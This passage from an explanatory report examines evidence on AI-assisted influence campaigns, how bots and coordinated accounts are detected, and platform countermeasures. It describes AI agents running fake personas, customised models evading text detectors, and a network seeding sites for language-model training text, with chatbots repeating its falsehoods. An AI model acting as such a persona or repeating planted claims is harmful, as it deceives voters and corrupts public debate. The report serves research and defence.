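Failing to find an effect doesn't prove that the effect is small, so the researchers also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 attitude measures, they could exclude effects above 0.2 standard deviations. That limit is fairly loose, since it is nearly six times the 0.034 standard deviations by which the hidden chatbot persuasion tested by Velez and colleagues moved opinions in eight weeks.

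The estimated shift in votes was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. About 21% of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and 0.78% of them, the upper end of the interval, switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, the switchers would make up 0.16% of all voters. Each switch changes the gap by two votes, so the margin would move by about 0.33 points, less than half of the 0.77 points by which Trump won Wisconsin.

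The study has more serious limits. The Russian posts didn't reach people at random, so those who received many of them differed from the others in ways that a survey can't fully capture. The results depend heavily on a small, mostly Republican group, and the same posts might have affected undecided voters differently. Some posts in people's timelines may have gone unread, which would tend to make any real effect look smaller. The study covers only text on Twitter, not Facebook or the hacked Democratic emails.

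Bail and colleagues reported a similar result in 2020, in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact*. They found no substantial change in attitudes or behaviour among people who had interacted with the accounts. Eady and colleagues point out, however, that the data cover a single month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts. The study therefore adds only a little to the evidence about 2016.

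### Changing what people talk about

A campaign may work without changing anyone's beliefs. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University tracked 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, which a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 planted over a year and a half. One was that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. They explain their method to Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*. Nobody had been using the word "Cartier" in posts about Zelenskyy, and nobody could repeat the story without it, so they counted how often the two words appeared together before and after the story came out. On average, a planted story made up about 8% of everything posted about Zelenskyy on X in the week after it came out.

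That is a large share, and Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate it. But it measures conversation, which includes the campaign's own output as well as real engagement, and it counts a post mocking the jewellery story the same as one repeating it in earnest. The researchers also picked well-documented stories, which probably did better than those that drew little notice.

Storm-1516 worked through influencers whose followers were already inclined to believe the story. The Chinese operators of the data-centre accounts started with accounts that had no followers, and Linvill found 90 posts from them and hardly any sign of readers. A language model can write the story for either kind of campaign, but the operators have to find the followers some other way.

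Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. This is plausible, and it would make synthetic consensus useful even if it convinced no ordinary reader. The 8% figure doesn't test this argument, because a test would require evidence of what policymakers concluded.

### What adopting AI changed

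*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that a propaganda site with ties to Russia published before and after its operators adopted generative AI. After the change, the operators published more disinformation on a broader range of subjects. The AI-assisted articles were still persuasive in a survey experiment, in which participants were given an article to read. Producing more without becoming less convincing is a clear gain for a propagandist if people visit the site.

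Sadek and Fulde-Hardy studied nine operations and found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality stayed low and engagement figures suggested that few real people interacted with the content. One network laundered articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN through apparently independent news sites, but left CGTN's logo on some of the pictures. A set of X accounts repeated pro-China and anti-China campaigns weekly, but gained no traction beyond artificial amplification. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy conclude that researchers' expectations of more sophisticated, convincing campaigns were largely overstated.

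However, a story that draws little engagement on an operator's own account can still reach a wide audience through other people's accounts. One of the nine operations, a Russia-linked network of fake news sites called CopyCop, drew minimal engagement, but the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference judged that it was already highly visible.

### From followers to changed opinions

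The calculation below assumes a campaign with 80,000 followers, about as many as the Iranian agents had. Its other inputs are also assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Assumption | Cautious | People left | Generous | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | – | 80,000 | – | 80,000 |
| Share who are real people | 50% | 40,000 | 90% | 72,000 |
| Share of those who see a political post | 20% | 8,000 | 60% | 43,200 |
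| Share of those who read it properly | 25% | 2,000 | 50% | 21,600 |
| Share of those who don't already agree | 30% | 600 | 50% | 10,800 |
| Share of those who change their minds | 1% | 6 | 3% | 324 |

The two answers differ by a factor of 54, so neither is a reliable estimate. Both are tiny for a national electorate, though 324 people could decide a town council seat if they all lived in the town. Both are probably too high, because the calculation treats the steps as independent, when the followers most likely to read a political post are those who already agree with it.

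If three-quarters of the audience came through other people's reposts, as in 2016, the total audience would be four times the direct audience, and the generous estimate would rise to about 1,300. A story in a newspaper with a million readers would multiply the figure in the first row by more than twelve.

The table doesn't include the number of posts. Cheap agents can publish a hundred times as many, but this helps only if it attracts followers or gets more of them to see the posts. A stronger reason to worry about automation is that one operator could run a hundred such networks. On these assumptions, the hundred networks would change between 600 and 32,400 minds if their audiences didn't overlap and the platforms took no action against any of them.

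### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Sceptics can point to consistent evidence that these campaigns have little effect. Most of the content from the nine operations that Anthropic examined drew little or no authentic engagement, and the best study of a campaign on Twitter found no change in views or votes. After the 2024 elections, which many people had expected AI to disrupt, Meta concluded that the risks "did not materialize in a significant way". A good explanation is that AI makes writing easier, but difficulty with writing seldom held these campaigns back. They lacked an audience that trusted them and had to compete with a large amount of domestic news and politics.

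Schroeder and colleagues accept the 2016 finding but attribute the weak result partly to the limits of human labour, which restricted how much the trolls could post and how quickly they could adjust. AI agents could overcome those limits, in which case the failures of human-run operations are a poor guide to how AI-run ones will perform. They say the trolls also wanted to sow uncertainty and distrust, which a survey about policy and candidates doesn't measure.

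The first part of this reply is still a forecast, since *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper with the same lead author, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. DiResta, writing the same month, also treats the effect on public opinion as an open question. The evidence so far favours the sceptics on whether the campaigns change opinions. It is weaker evidence about future agents, particularly ones that spend months earning a community's trust before they mention politics.

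### Harms that opinion surveys may miss

Schroeder and colleagues think that, besides persuading people, swarms could make a view seem to have support across political divides by spreading it through many separate communities. People tend to adjust their opinions to what their peers appear to think, and may then repeat the view themselves.

The campaigns do damage because the opinions people read are no longer independent. Suppose 100 residents each estimate how many passengers a railway will carry, and a typical estimate is wrong by 10%. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by only 1% (10 ÷ √100). If one operator writes all 100 estimates, the average is no better than a single guess, and the operator may have chosen the estimates to mislead. A reader who can't tell that one operator wrote them all will think the average is ten times as precise as it is.

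Harassment can do harm without changing anyone's opinion except its target's. The operators behind "Data Center Bandwagon" also asked ChatGPT to write insults about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, to direct at his team's X account. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. If another model had written thousands of these comments and Li had stopped posting, the operators would have silenced a critic, but a survey of X users would probably have shown no change in opinion.

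Effects on trust are harder to assess, partly because publicity about a campaign can damage trust as much as the campaign itself. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt everyone they meet online, and that real users will be accused of being bots. Based on their null result, Eady and colleagues similarly suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Overstating a weak campaign can therefore help its operator, which is a reason to publish engagement figures along with the number of fake accounts.

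Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, because people might move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets, and platforms have a commercial reason to step in before users leave in disgust. The harms can still be measured. Eady and colleagues tested people's positions, their perceptions of the candidates and their votes, but not what they thought other Americans believed, which is probably the first thing that synthetic consensus would change.

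An experiment on false majorities with human readers would have to separate the effect of many accounts agreeing from the effect of repetition, as the test with language-model agents did. It could show everyone the same arguments equally often, from either one account or twenty, then ask what they think and what they believe most others think. If using twenty accounts changed only the second answer, the campaign would have created a false majority without persuading anyone, and an ordinary poll that asks only for people's own opinions would miss it.

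Campaigns can also reach people through AI chatbots instead of the feed. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. A voter who got the story from a chatbot would have left no like or repost for an investigator to count. Schroeder and colleagues think a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda is built to spread claims this way, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit but that programs collecting training text for language models can read. Its lack of human readers therefore doesn't show that it has failed.

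## How automated and coordinated accounts are detected

Investigators can score each account individually for signs of automation, judge whether a machine wrote its posts, or check whether several accounts behave too much alike to be independent. The first two methods are unreliable when the accounts run on language models. Comparing accounts works better, but investigators can't use it to distinguish a hired network from a group of sincere campaigners, so they still have to find out who controls the accounts.

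### Scoring one account at a time

Before ChatGPT, many academic studies of Twitter bots relied on Botometer, a free tool that researchers at Indiana University released in May 2014 as BotOrNot. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) explains that the tool compared each account with known bots on more than 1,000 features, including the account's age, how often it tweeted and who retweeted whom. A program trained on accounts labelled "human" or "bot" combined the features into a score, later shown on a scale from 0 to 5. Researchers usually counted any account scoring above 2.5 as a bot.

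Botometer's scores were often wrong. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports that in April 2018 the tool classed 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure had fallen to 0.4%, but the tool still misclassified 12% of Nobel laureates. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the politicians' accounts had been added to the training data in the meantime. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tested 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans and found the scores imprecise, especially in a second language.

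Gallwitz and Kreil then checked a published study of tweets about vaccines, which had used Botometer to label almost 198,000 accounts as bots. In a sample of 121 of these accounts, they found that people ran 116, with no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and scientists. The other five used some harmless automation, such as a feed of research jobs.

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious bot posing as a person. A year later, Yang and Menczer described a network of them, the fox8 botnet, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). These were the first well-documented bots that used a language model. Botometer, a detection tool from Yang and Menczer's university, had previously mistaken thousands of people for bots, and it caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its training data predated ChatGPT, and the bots mixed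 posts, replies and retweets much as a person would.

Newer detectors have much better reported results. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile, the order in which it posts, replies and reposts, and an estimate of how likely its tweets are to be machine-written. The system classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on one public collection of language-model bots and 97.50% on another. One of the collections is fox8, whose bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency and whose human accounts come from older datasets on other subjects. The other comes from a simulation. A detector could do well on both by learning patterns specific to these collections, and neither contains the kind of agent that operators were using in 2026. Wang and colleagues chose them because few such datasets exist.

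### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if bots are rare. Suppose X checks one million accounts, of which 10,000 (1%) are automated. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of bots and 95% of people would flag 9,500 bots and 49,500 people (5% of 990,000). Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged accounts would be bots.

The result depends heavily on how common bots are, as the table shows for the same detector and the same million accounts.

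| Share of accounts that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 15% | 142,500 | 42,500 | 77% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |

Test collections often contain as many bots as people, so a detector's flags may be correct much less often on a platform where bots are rarer. If TRACE-Bot kept its 98.46% accuracy for both bots and people, which is optimistic, 39% of its flags would be correct when 1% of accounts are bots. For 90% of flags to be correct at that same share, a detector that catches 95% of the bots could wrongly flag only about one person in 940.

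Gallwitz and Kreil point out a further problem with using a detector to estimate how common bots are: the right cut-off for the score itself depends on how common they are. One study had reported that 9.9% of the followers of German political parties were bots. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it 20 months later with the same cut-off, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots.

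A flag therefore justifies reviewing an account but is weak grounds for suspending it. Checking 59,000 accounts by hand takes a lot of work, but an investigator who picks from these accounts will find bots sixteen times as often as one who picks accounts at random.

### Recognising machine-written posts

Language models tend to choose likely words, so many detectors run a text through a model and measure how predictable its words are. Others are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both kinds need enough text for small differences to add up, so they work less well on a post on X, which may have only twenty words, than on an essay with hundreds.

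Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors of AI-written text on tweets about 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. They generated 505,159 posts with models from OpenAI and Meta and compared them with real tweets written before March 2022, when few people were posting AI text. Their best detector, which was trained on examples from the same model it was tested on, was 99.9% accurate on posts by the standard version of GPT-4o and 72% accurate on posts by a customised version.

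Investigators seldom have examples from the operator's own model, so they usually have to rely on a ready-made tool. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right about 94.5% of the time on text from standard GPT-4o but 49% of the time on text from the customised version, which is no better than chance. Text detection may therefore catch careless operators who use an ordinary chatbot, but it is weak evidence against anyone who has customised a model, and a detector's failure to flag a post doesn't show that a person wrote it.

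Because tweets are short, Yang and Menczer averaged a detector's scores over all of an account's recent tweets. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fox8 bots averaged 57.7 and the human accounts 48.6, but the human scores varied far more. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the best cut-off, 52.7, would catch about 97% of the bots and wrongly flag about a third of the human accounts. In the example with a million accounts, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct.

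Many real people also post text that a model wrote. Yang and Menczer searched for tweets containing "as an AI language model" and checked a sample of the accounts by hand. They judged that 76% probably belonged to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's output. Dawkins and colleagues write that AI helps people write in a language they don't know well, and that detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others. A platform that removed every account with machine-written posts would silence some of these people and miss paid trolls who write their own posts.

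### How well people recognise AI accounts

Readers do little better than the software. In an early experiment, *LLMs Among Us* (Radivojevic, Clark and Brenner, 2024), people discussed politics with bots on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The experiment had three rounds of four days each, with bots running on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, according to the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us*. Participants knew that some of the accounts were bots, but they identified accounts correctly only 42% of the time, worse than guessing at random. A bot's persona affected their accuracy much more than the model behind it did. In a follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), people read a finished discussion without taking part, and again they were right 42% of the time.

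Those models are old, but later studies have not been much more encouraging. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues showed 203 people a real Reddit conversation next to an artificial one on the same subject and asked which was human. They chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were right more often when the artificial conversation was written by GPT-4o (66%) than by the open-weight model Llama 3 (56%). The people who did best mostly said they had noticed the tone, such as a lack of sarcasm and humour. For single tweets, Dawkins and colleagues found that people were 61% accurate on standard GPT-4o and 54% on the customised version.

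Most errors come from assuming that the writer is human. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 67% of human-written posts but only 43% of AI-altered posts. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) also found that people tended to answer "human", and that they had the most trouble with posts without a picture.

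The assumption is sensible where most accounts are human, because suspicious readers also mistake human posts for AI. The LinkedIn participants called about 22% of the human-written posts AI. If they judged 10,000 posts, 100 of which involved AI, they would catch 43 of those but also flag about 2,200 human-written posts, so only about 2% of their accusations would be right. People accuse others less freely in ordinary life than when a researcher asks them to judge, but so many false accusations are still a good reason to be wary when someone in an argument calls an opponent a bot.

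*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, 17 of which, with 2,285 people in total, expressed doubt that people could spot AI content better than chance. Conversation may help, since one of the best results, 85%, came from women who had a conversation after learning that the other party might be a chatbot. But the Mastodon participants had the same warning and could also talk to the bots.

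People's reports are still useful when combined with software. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied people who spent five days on an experimental social network where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots. The participants' pooled reports were more accurate than several ready-made detectors, and combining the two worked best. However, nobody reported 38 of the bots, and participants got no better at spotting bots over the five days.

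### Finding accounts that act together

The fox8 accounts looked human individually, but their connections to each other were very unusual. Each followed about 13 of the others, and this number varied far less than it does among ordinary users. Any two were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people who tweeted about AI. Fake accounts have to work together to be useful to a campaign, and this leaves patterns that can't be seen in any single profile.

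*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for finding coordinated accounts. The investigator chooses a type of action that independent users would rarely have in common, such as sharing the same obscure links. Software then lists each account's actions, measures how similar the lists are, links the most similar pairs, and groups linked accounts into clusters. Finally, a person examines each cluster.

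Take three accounts that post about the invented railway. The table counts how often each has shared four links.

| Account | Article on frightened cattle | Cartoon of the minister | Petition | New timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two accounts share links in the same proportions and 0 if they have no links in common. Calculating it means multiplying the two accounts' counts for each link, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which for account A is √(4 + 4 + 1 + 0) = 3. The other two lists also have a length of 3.

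- A and B: (2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0) ÷ (3×3) = 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89
- B and C: (2×0 + 1×1 + 2×2 + 0×2) ÷ (3×3) = 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56
- A and C: (2×0 + 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×2) ÷ (3×3) = 4 ÷ 9 = 0.44

With a threshold of 0.8, only A and B are linked. With a threshold of 0.5, B and C are linked too, which puts all three accounts in one suspected network even though the similarity between A and C is below 0.5. If C is a resident who signed the petition and wanted to know when the trains would run, she comes under suspicion only because of the lower threshold.

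Analyses usually give popular items less weight, since thousands of strangers may share the same front-page story. Pacheco and colleagues compared accounts by which posts about Syria's White Helmets they had retweeted, and kept only the 0.5% of links that joined the most similar accounts. This strict cutoff reduces false alarms, but it always keeps some links, even when nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues suggest comparing the links with what chance alone would produce. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) describes another check, which is to test the method on 26 known influence campaigns and a control group of ordinary users.

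Comparing several types of action also helps. According to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of these methods, researchers have compared accounts' texts and hashtags, and some link similar posts instead of similar accounts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combines comparisons of whom accounts reposted and which hashtags, links, words and images they used. Its 11 largest clusters contained 542 of the 49,333 accounts that showed any similarity (1.1%), few enough for an investigator to examine one by one.

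AI agents should make some of this harder, because they can vary their wording and tone, and operators adapt to detection. But the cooperating agents in the University of Southern California simulation mostly reposted one another, which is the kind of pattern this method finds. Real operators might be more careful because they have to avoid moderators.

### How sincere activists get flagged

Suppose A and B belong to a farmers' union that emailed all its members the same links to share. Their similarity is still 0.89. The calculation uses only what the accounts did, so it cannot distinguish union members from fake personas that behave the same way.

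Pacheco and colleagues searched tweets from before the 2018 US midterm elections for accounts that had used the same sequence of hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one of those days had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president about gun deaths on its users' behalf. The accounts were plainly coordinated, but if each belonged to a person who had chosen to install the app, they represented 404 people. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, a search for accounts posting the same images found one cluster that supported the protesters and two that opposed them. Strangers can also post identical text because they used the same share button on a news site.

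Bot scores alone can't reliably identify coordinated accounts, because people can also coordinate by hand, for good or bad reasons. Pacheco and colleagues found that many coordinated accounts had human-like Botometer scores, including most of those in two of the three cases they could check.

Investigators need evidence of who controls the accounts to tell a union whose members post together from a contractor running fake accounts. LKM's fake newsrooms published in unison, which was suspicious, but their shared web deployment was stronger evidence. A union can also usually show that its members are real, which a contractor cannot do for an invented farmer. Protest movements are at particular risk of false accusation because they ask their supporters to do the same thing at the same time.

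### Why Meta looks at behaviour

Meta's investigators, like its rules, focus on behaviour rather than the content of posts. Meta found the AI-using networks in its August 2026 report this way, and argues that operators can't easily hide all their traces. Better writing makes a persona more convincing but doesn't change who set up the account or which other accounts it supports.

Meta also uses behaviour to recognise returning operators. Doppelganger, Russia's most persistent covert campaign, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026 and returned in March to criticise Hungary's opposition before the country's election. It used the same tactics on a new subject and target country, and Meta detected it before the vote. A filter trained on the campaign's earlier posts about France and Germany might well have missed it.

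Meta concludes that behavioural detection "remains effective", but it can count only the networks it has found. Its evidence does show that using AI has not been enough to protect operators from discovery.

### Russian and Chinese accounts on X

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* is one of the few recent attempts to count such accounts on X. The company sells this kind of analysis, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the threat as serious and its methods as reliable. The company trained models to find accounts that promote Russia or China, don't disclose any government connection, and are either automated or misrepresent who runs them, so the count excludes openly pro-Chinese users who post by hand.

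Two Six Technologies found between 5,000 and 11,000 such accounts for each country in 2024, 2025 and 2026, with no major increase. Over that period, the accounts halved their posting and used more pictures. The typical pro-Russian account now posts in six languages, up from two. The accounts also behave less like bots now. The company takes this as evidence that operators are using AI to improve quality rather than increase quantity.

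A typical fake account got only one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts each year that had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, some from other fake accounts. These 15 or so accounts wrote much of the material that the rest reposted.

The company says its models had an average precision of 86% and an average recall of 83%, which means that 86% of the accounts they flagged were flagged correctly, and that they caught 83% of the accounts they should have flagged. At those rates, if the models flagged 10,000 accounts, about 1,400 of the flags would be wrong, and the models would miss roughly 1,760 other accounts. These rates are good for this kind of work, but they depend on the sample the company used for testing, as the base-rate example shows.

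Two Six Technologies' finding that operators are not widely using AI agents to create new accounts is less secure, because its method leaves out accounts that exist to push a single story and accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. The method would probably have excluded the invented Americans who complained about electricity bills. The steady total is therefore good evidence about long-lived, openly partisan networks but poor evidence about disposable accounts, which agents would be most likely to produce in bulk. The fall in posts could also be overstated if the models now miss more of the busiest accounts.

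### What outside researchers can still see

Until 2023, academics could collect large amounts of Twitter data for free through its API, which lets software request posts and profiles directly. Much of the evidence about Twitter depends on this access, which also let researchers check each other's claims. For example, Gallwitz and Kreil could test the study of German party followers by downloading more than half a million follower accounts and scoring them themselves. In May 2023, near the end of this period, Yang and Menczer could still draw a random sample of 4,000 active accounts to try out their detector.

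Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, so Botometer could no longer fetch an account's recent tweets and score them on request. OSoMe's *botometer*, the software notes from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, explains that since June 2024 the service has relied on stored scores based on data from before June 2023. It therefore has no stored score for an account that an agent opened after that date. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* adds that the service can calculate new scores if users supply the data, but that data is now expensive to get.

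The loss also makes detectors harder to develop, because researchers need recent examples of both bots and people and increasingly have to reuse old collections. This is partly why a system published in 2026 was tested on bots from 2023. Researchers need random samples even more, to estimate how common bots are on X today. Without at least a rough estimate, they can't work out what share of a detector's flags are correct.

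Researchers can still get data in several ways, though none fully replaces what they had. They can pay X for it. European law gives qualifying researchers a right to request public data, and regulators have penalised X over that right. Some researchers use material from earlier investigations, as Linvill did when he searched Clemson's records of suspended accounts. Meta publishes technical details of the networks it removes so that others can look for the same operators elsewhere, which may lead to accounts on X. Researchers can also ask users to install a browser extension that records what they see in their feeds, as Piccardi and colleagues did. This captures posts from fake accounts that users see, but not the rest of the network behind those posts.

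## How platforms limit fake accounts and their reach

Even a good detector wrongly flags many real people, so platforms can't rely on suspending every suspicious account. They also try to make fake accounts expensive to open, require bots to identify themselves, tell readers where an account is based and limit how many people see its posts. The railway contractor would encounter these measures in roughly that order, and most of them also burden honest users.

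### Sign-up checks and fees

When someone opens an account, a platform can ask them to confirm a phone number or solve a puzzle that is difficult for software. These steps make each account take slightly more effort or money to open, though they don't identify the person opening it. Someone opening one account barely notices the difference, but it adds up for an operator opening ten thousand.

Black-market prices give a rough idea of how well platforms limit fake accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a test by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, found that a fake X account cost about 1.3 euro cents in 2025. An Instagram account cost 0.8 cents, a Facebook account 8.6 cents, and an account on the Russian network VKontakte 71.5 cents. At X's price, 10,000 accounts would cost the contractor €130, less than the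 wages for reviewing 10,000 cheap AI-written replies.

The researchers also tried to open accounts automatically. This was harder on X than on TikTok or YouTube, but their software could still register accounts there. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts immediately. X's checks therefore appear weaker than Facebook's and Bluesky's, which is consistent with its low prices.

X sells a subscription that comes with a blue check mark, and buying it for every account greatly raises the cost of running a large fake network. If it cost $8 a month, check marks for 10,000 personas would cost $80,000 a month, while check marks for 50 would cost $400. Fees like this price out large, crude networks but do little to stop small, careful ones. The check mark may even make a persona more convincing, because some readers take it as proof of identity when it mainly shows that somebody paid. X separately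 checks identity documents for some features through a company called Au10tix.

If the platform favours users who pay, it puts honest users who don't at a disadvantage. Schroeder and colleagues worry that as AI posts fill people's feeds, both readers and ranking algorithms will rely more on check marks and follower counts. Celebrities would then become more prominent at the expense of ordinary people, even if the platform had removed every fake account.

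X also charges for some automated access. According to X, developers need a paid tier for commercial use of its API, and governments need the most expensive tier, Enterprise. The fees fall on people who use the official API, including researchers and the makers of harmless bots. X forbids automating the website by other means and threatens permanent suspension, but an operator already breaking the rules against fake accounts has little reason to follow this one.

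### The trade in aged accounts

New accounts look suspicious to platforms and readers, so accounts with some history are worth more to operators. Suppliers therefore create accounts long before operators need them.

The 575,000 Facebook accounts that Meta disabled in 2026 seem to have been created for sale. Someone in Pakistan used a script to create them in bursts, then left them almost entirely unused, apparently so that they would look old and legitimate when sold. Meta thinks the group that made the accounts probably meant them for others to use, but it can't rule out that the group planned to use them itself.

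Dormant accounts are hard to detect with the behavioural methods that Meta otherwise recommends, because they don't post, reply or befriend anyone. Meta found these ones partly through their registration data and partly through their names. A program had assembled the names from Hindi letters without regard for the language, and some were impossible to pronounce. A supplier who used a language model would presumably avoid that mistake, so registration data will probably remain useful for longer.

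Meta connected this stock to fraud, but influence operations get accounts from similar sources. The same report describes a network in France and Spain, probably working for Russian individuals, that targeted audiences in France and several African countries. Some of its fake profiles appear to have come from account farms.

IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts for its agents, but its co-founder said only a tenth of them worked. At that failure rate, buying accounts at 1.3 cents each would cost 13 cents per working account, which is still very little. The main benefit of finding a warehouse of dormant accounts early is that the platform can remove them before they deceive anyone. The main risk is that people who open an account, forget about it and come back years later could lose it, since their accounts look dormant too.

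### Proving that a person is behind an account

Personhood credentials would be a stronger check than a phone number. They digitally prove that their holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a passport office, would check someone's identity once and put a credential on their phone. When that person opened an X account, the phone would send X only a cryptographic proof that it held a valid credential and had not already used it to open an account there. If X allowed one account per person, a contractor with 1,000 personas would need credentials from 1,000 people.

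The main objection is privacy. An issuer that kept the wrong records could help a government find out who runs a dissident's account, and a check that began as optional could become a condition of posting. Supporters can reply that the cryptography can stop the issuer and the platform from matching their records even if they cooperate. This is convincing if the system is built as designed, which ordinary users cannot check. Supporters can also reply that people could choose between several issuers, but this argument is weaker in a country where the state is the only issuer. They can also point out that the likely alternative, sending passports and selfies to every platform, is worse for privacy.

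Schroeder and colleagues favour stronger proof of where messages come from, but warn that millions of people have no formal ID, that biometric checks carry privacy risks, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They prioritise regulating the companies that sell manipulation.

Governments that run influence operations could issue credentials to people who don't exist. X would then have to decide which countries' credentials to trust, and refusing one country's would also shut out its honest citizens. A real person could also let an agent run their account, since the credential only limits how many accounts each person can have.

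According to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026), X now asks the user of a suspected bot account to send a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, which compare a face or fingerprint with one stored on the phone. X also plans to accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera.

It is sensible to use an unreliable detector to choose which accounts to ask for a video selfie. Most of the accounts it flags may belong to real people. Suspending them all would do serious harm, but recording a selfie takes each person only a few seconds. People with good reason not to send a video of their face to a social media company need another way to verify.

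A liveness check shows that a person is present at the time, but not whether they match the profile's biography or how many other accounts they run. It is not meant to catch paid trolls, who are real people.

### Labels for automated accounts

Agents that behave like the ones in the Iranian and Israeli campaigns would break many of X's rules on automation. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, require anyone to get written approval from X before running an AI bot that replies to people. Bots may not like posts, send unsolicited replies to large numbers of users or try to influence trending topics. One operator may run several automated accounts only if they do different jobs, for example if each account announces when the Hubble telescope passes over a different city.

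Bots that use the API must also carry an "Automated" label, name their operator in the profile and link to an account that a person runs. Even an approved AI bot must not pose as a human. X's *About automated account labels* explains that setting up the label connects the bot to its manager's account, so readers can see who is responsible.

If everyone followed these rules, readers would know which accounts were automated and who managed them, though not necessarily who was paying for them. But the label depends on the operator's honesty, so an earthquake-warning service will use it but a covert campaign won't. Readers who get used to seeing labels on bots might also trust unlabelled accounts more than they should.

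X's automation rules help with enforcement because hiding the automation is itself a violation. X doesn't have to prove that an unlabelled bot was part of an influence operation or that its posts were false. Penalties range from filtering posts out of search results to suspending the account. The rules also create paperwork for honest developers. A student who wants to build an AI bot that answers questions about birds needs the same written approval as a large company.

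### Country information and its errors

In November 2025, X began showing where accounts come from. Its "About this account" feature lists the country where an account is based, the country where its owner created it, the date it joined and any username changes (Human Rights Watch, *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety*, 2025).

Readers almost immediately found mismatches between accounts' claimed and listed locations. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts claiming to be American women who supported Donald Trump were based in Thailand. An account called the "Biggest Ivanka (News) Fanpage on X" had apparently connected through Nigeria's app store. Researchers at NewsGuard, which tracks online misinformation, found that popular accounts of supposed Americans were based in Eastern Europe, Asia and Africa. According to Fortune (2025), these accounts had been leading spreaders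 of misleading claims, including one that Democrats had bribed the moderators of a presidential debate.

None of this shows that a government ran the accounts. Someone in Thailand might be posing as a Trump supporter to earn money from American readers, or might be an American who lives there. The information is more useful when investigators already have other evidence. Huo (2025) reports that Darren Linvill had long suspected Iran's government of controlling certain accounts that posed as British and discussed Scottish independence. X then showed that one of these accounts had connected through the Iranian version of its Android app.

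The information was also sometimes wrong. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told users that the company had estimated some locations with an outdated database, and that the country of creation was wrong for some older accounts. Travel or a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another place, can also change the displayed country. X warns on some accounts that the country may be inaccurate. In a political argument, opponents may treat a wrong country as proof that a genuine user is a foreign agent.

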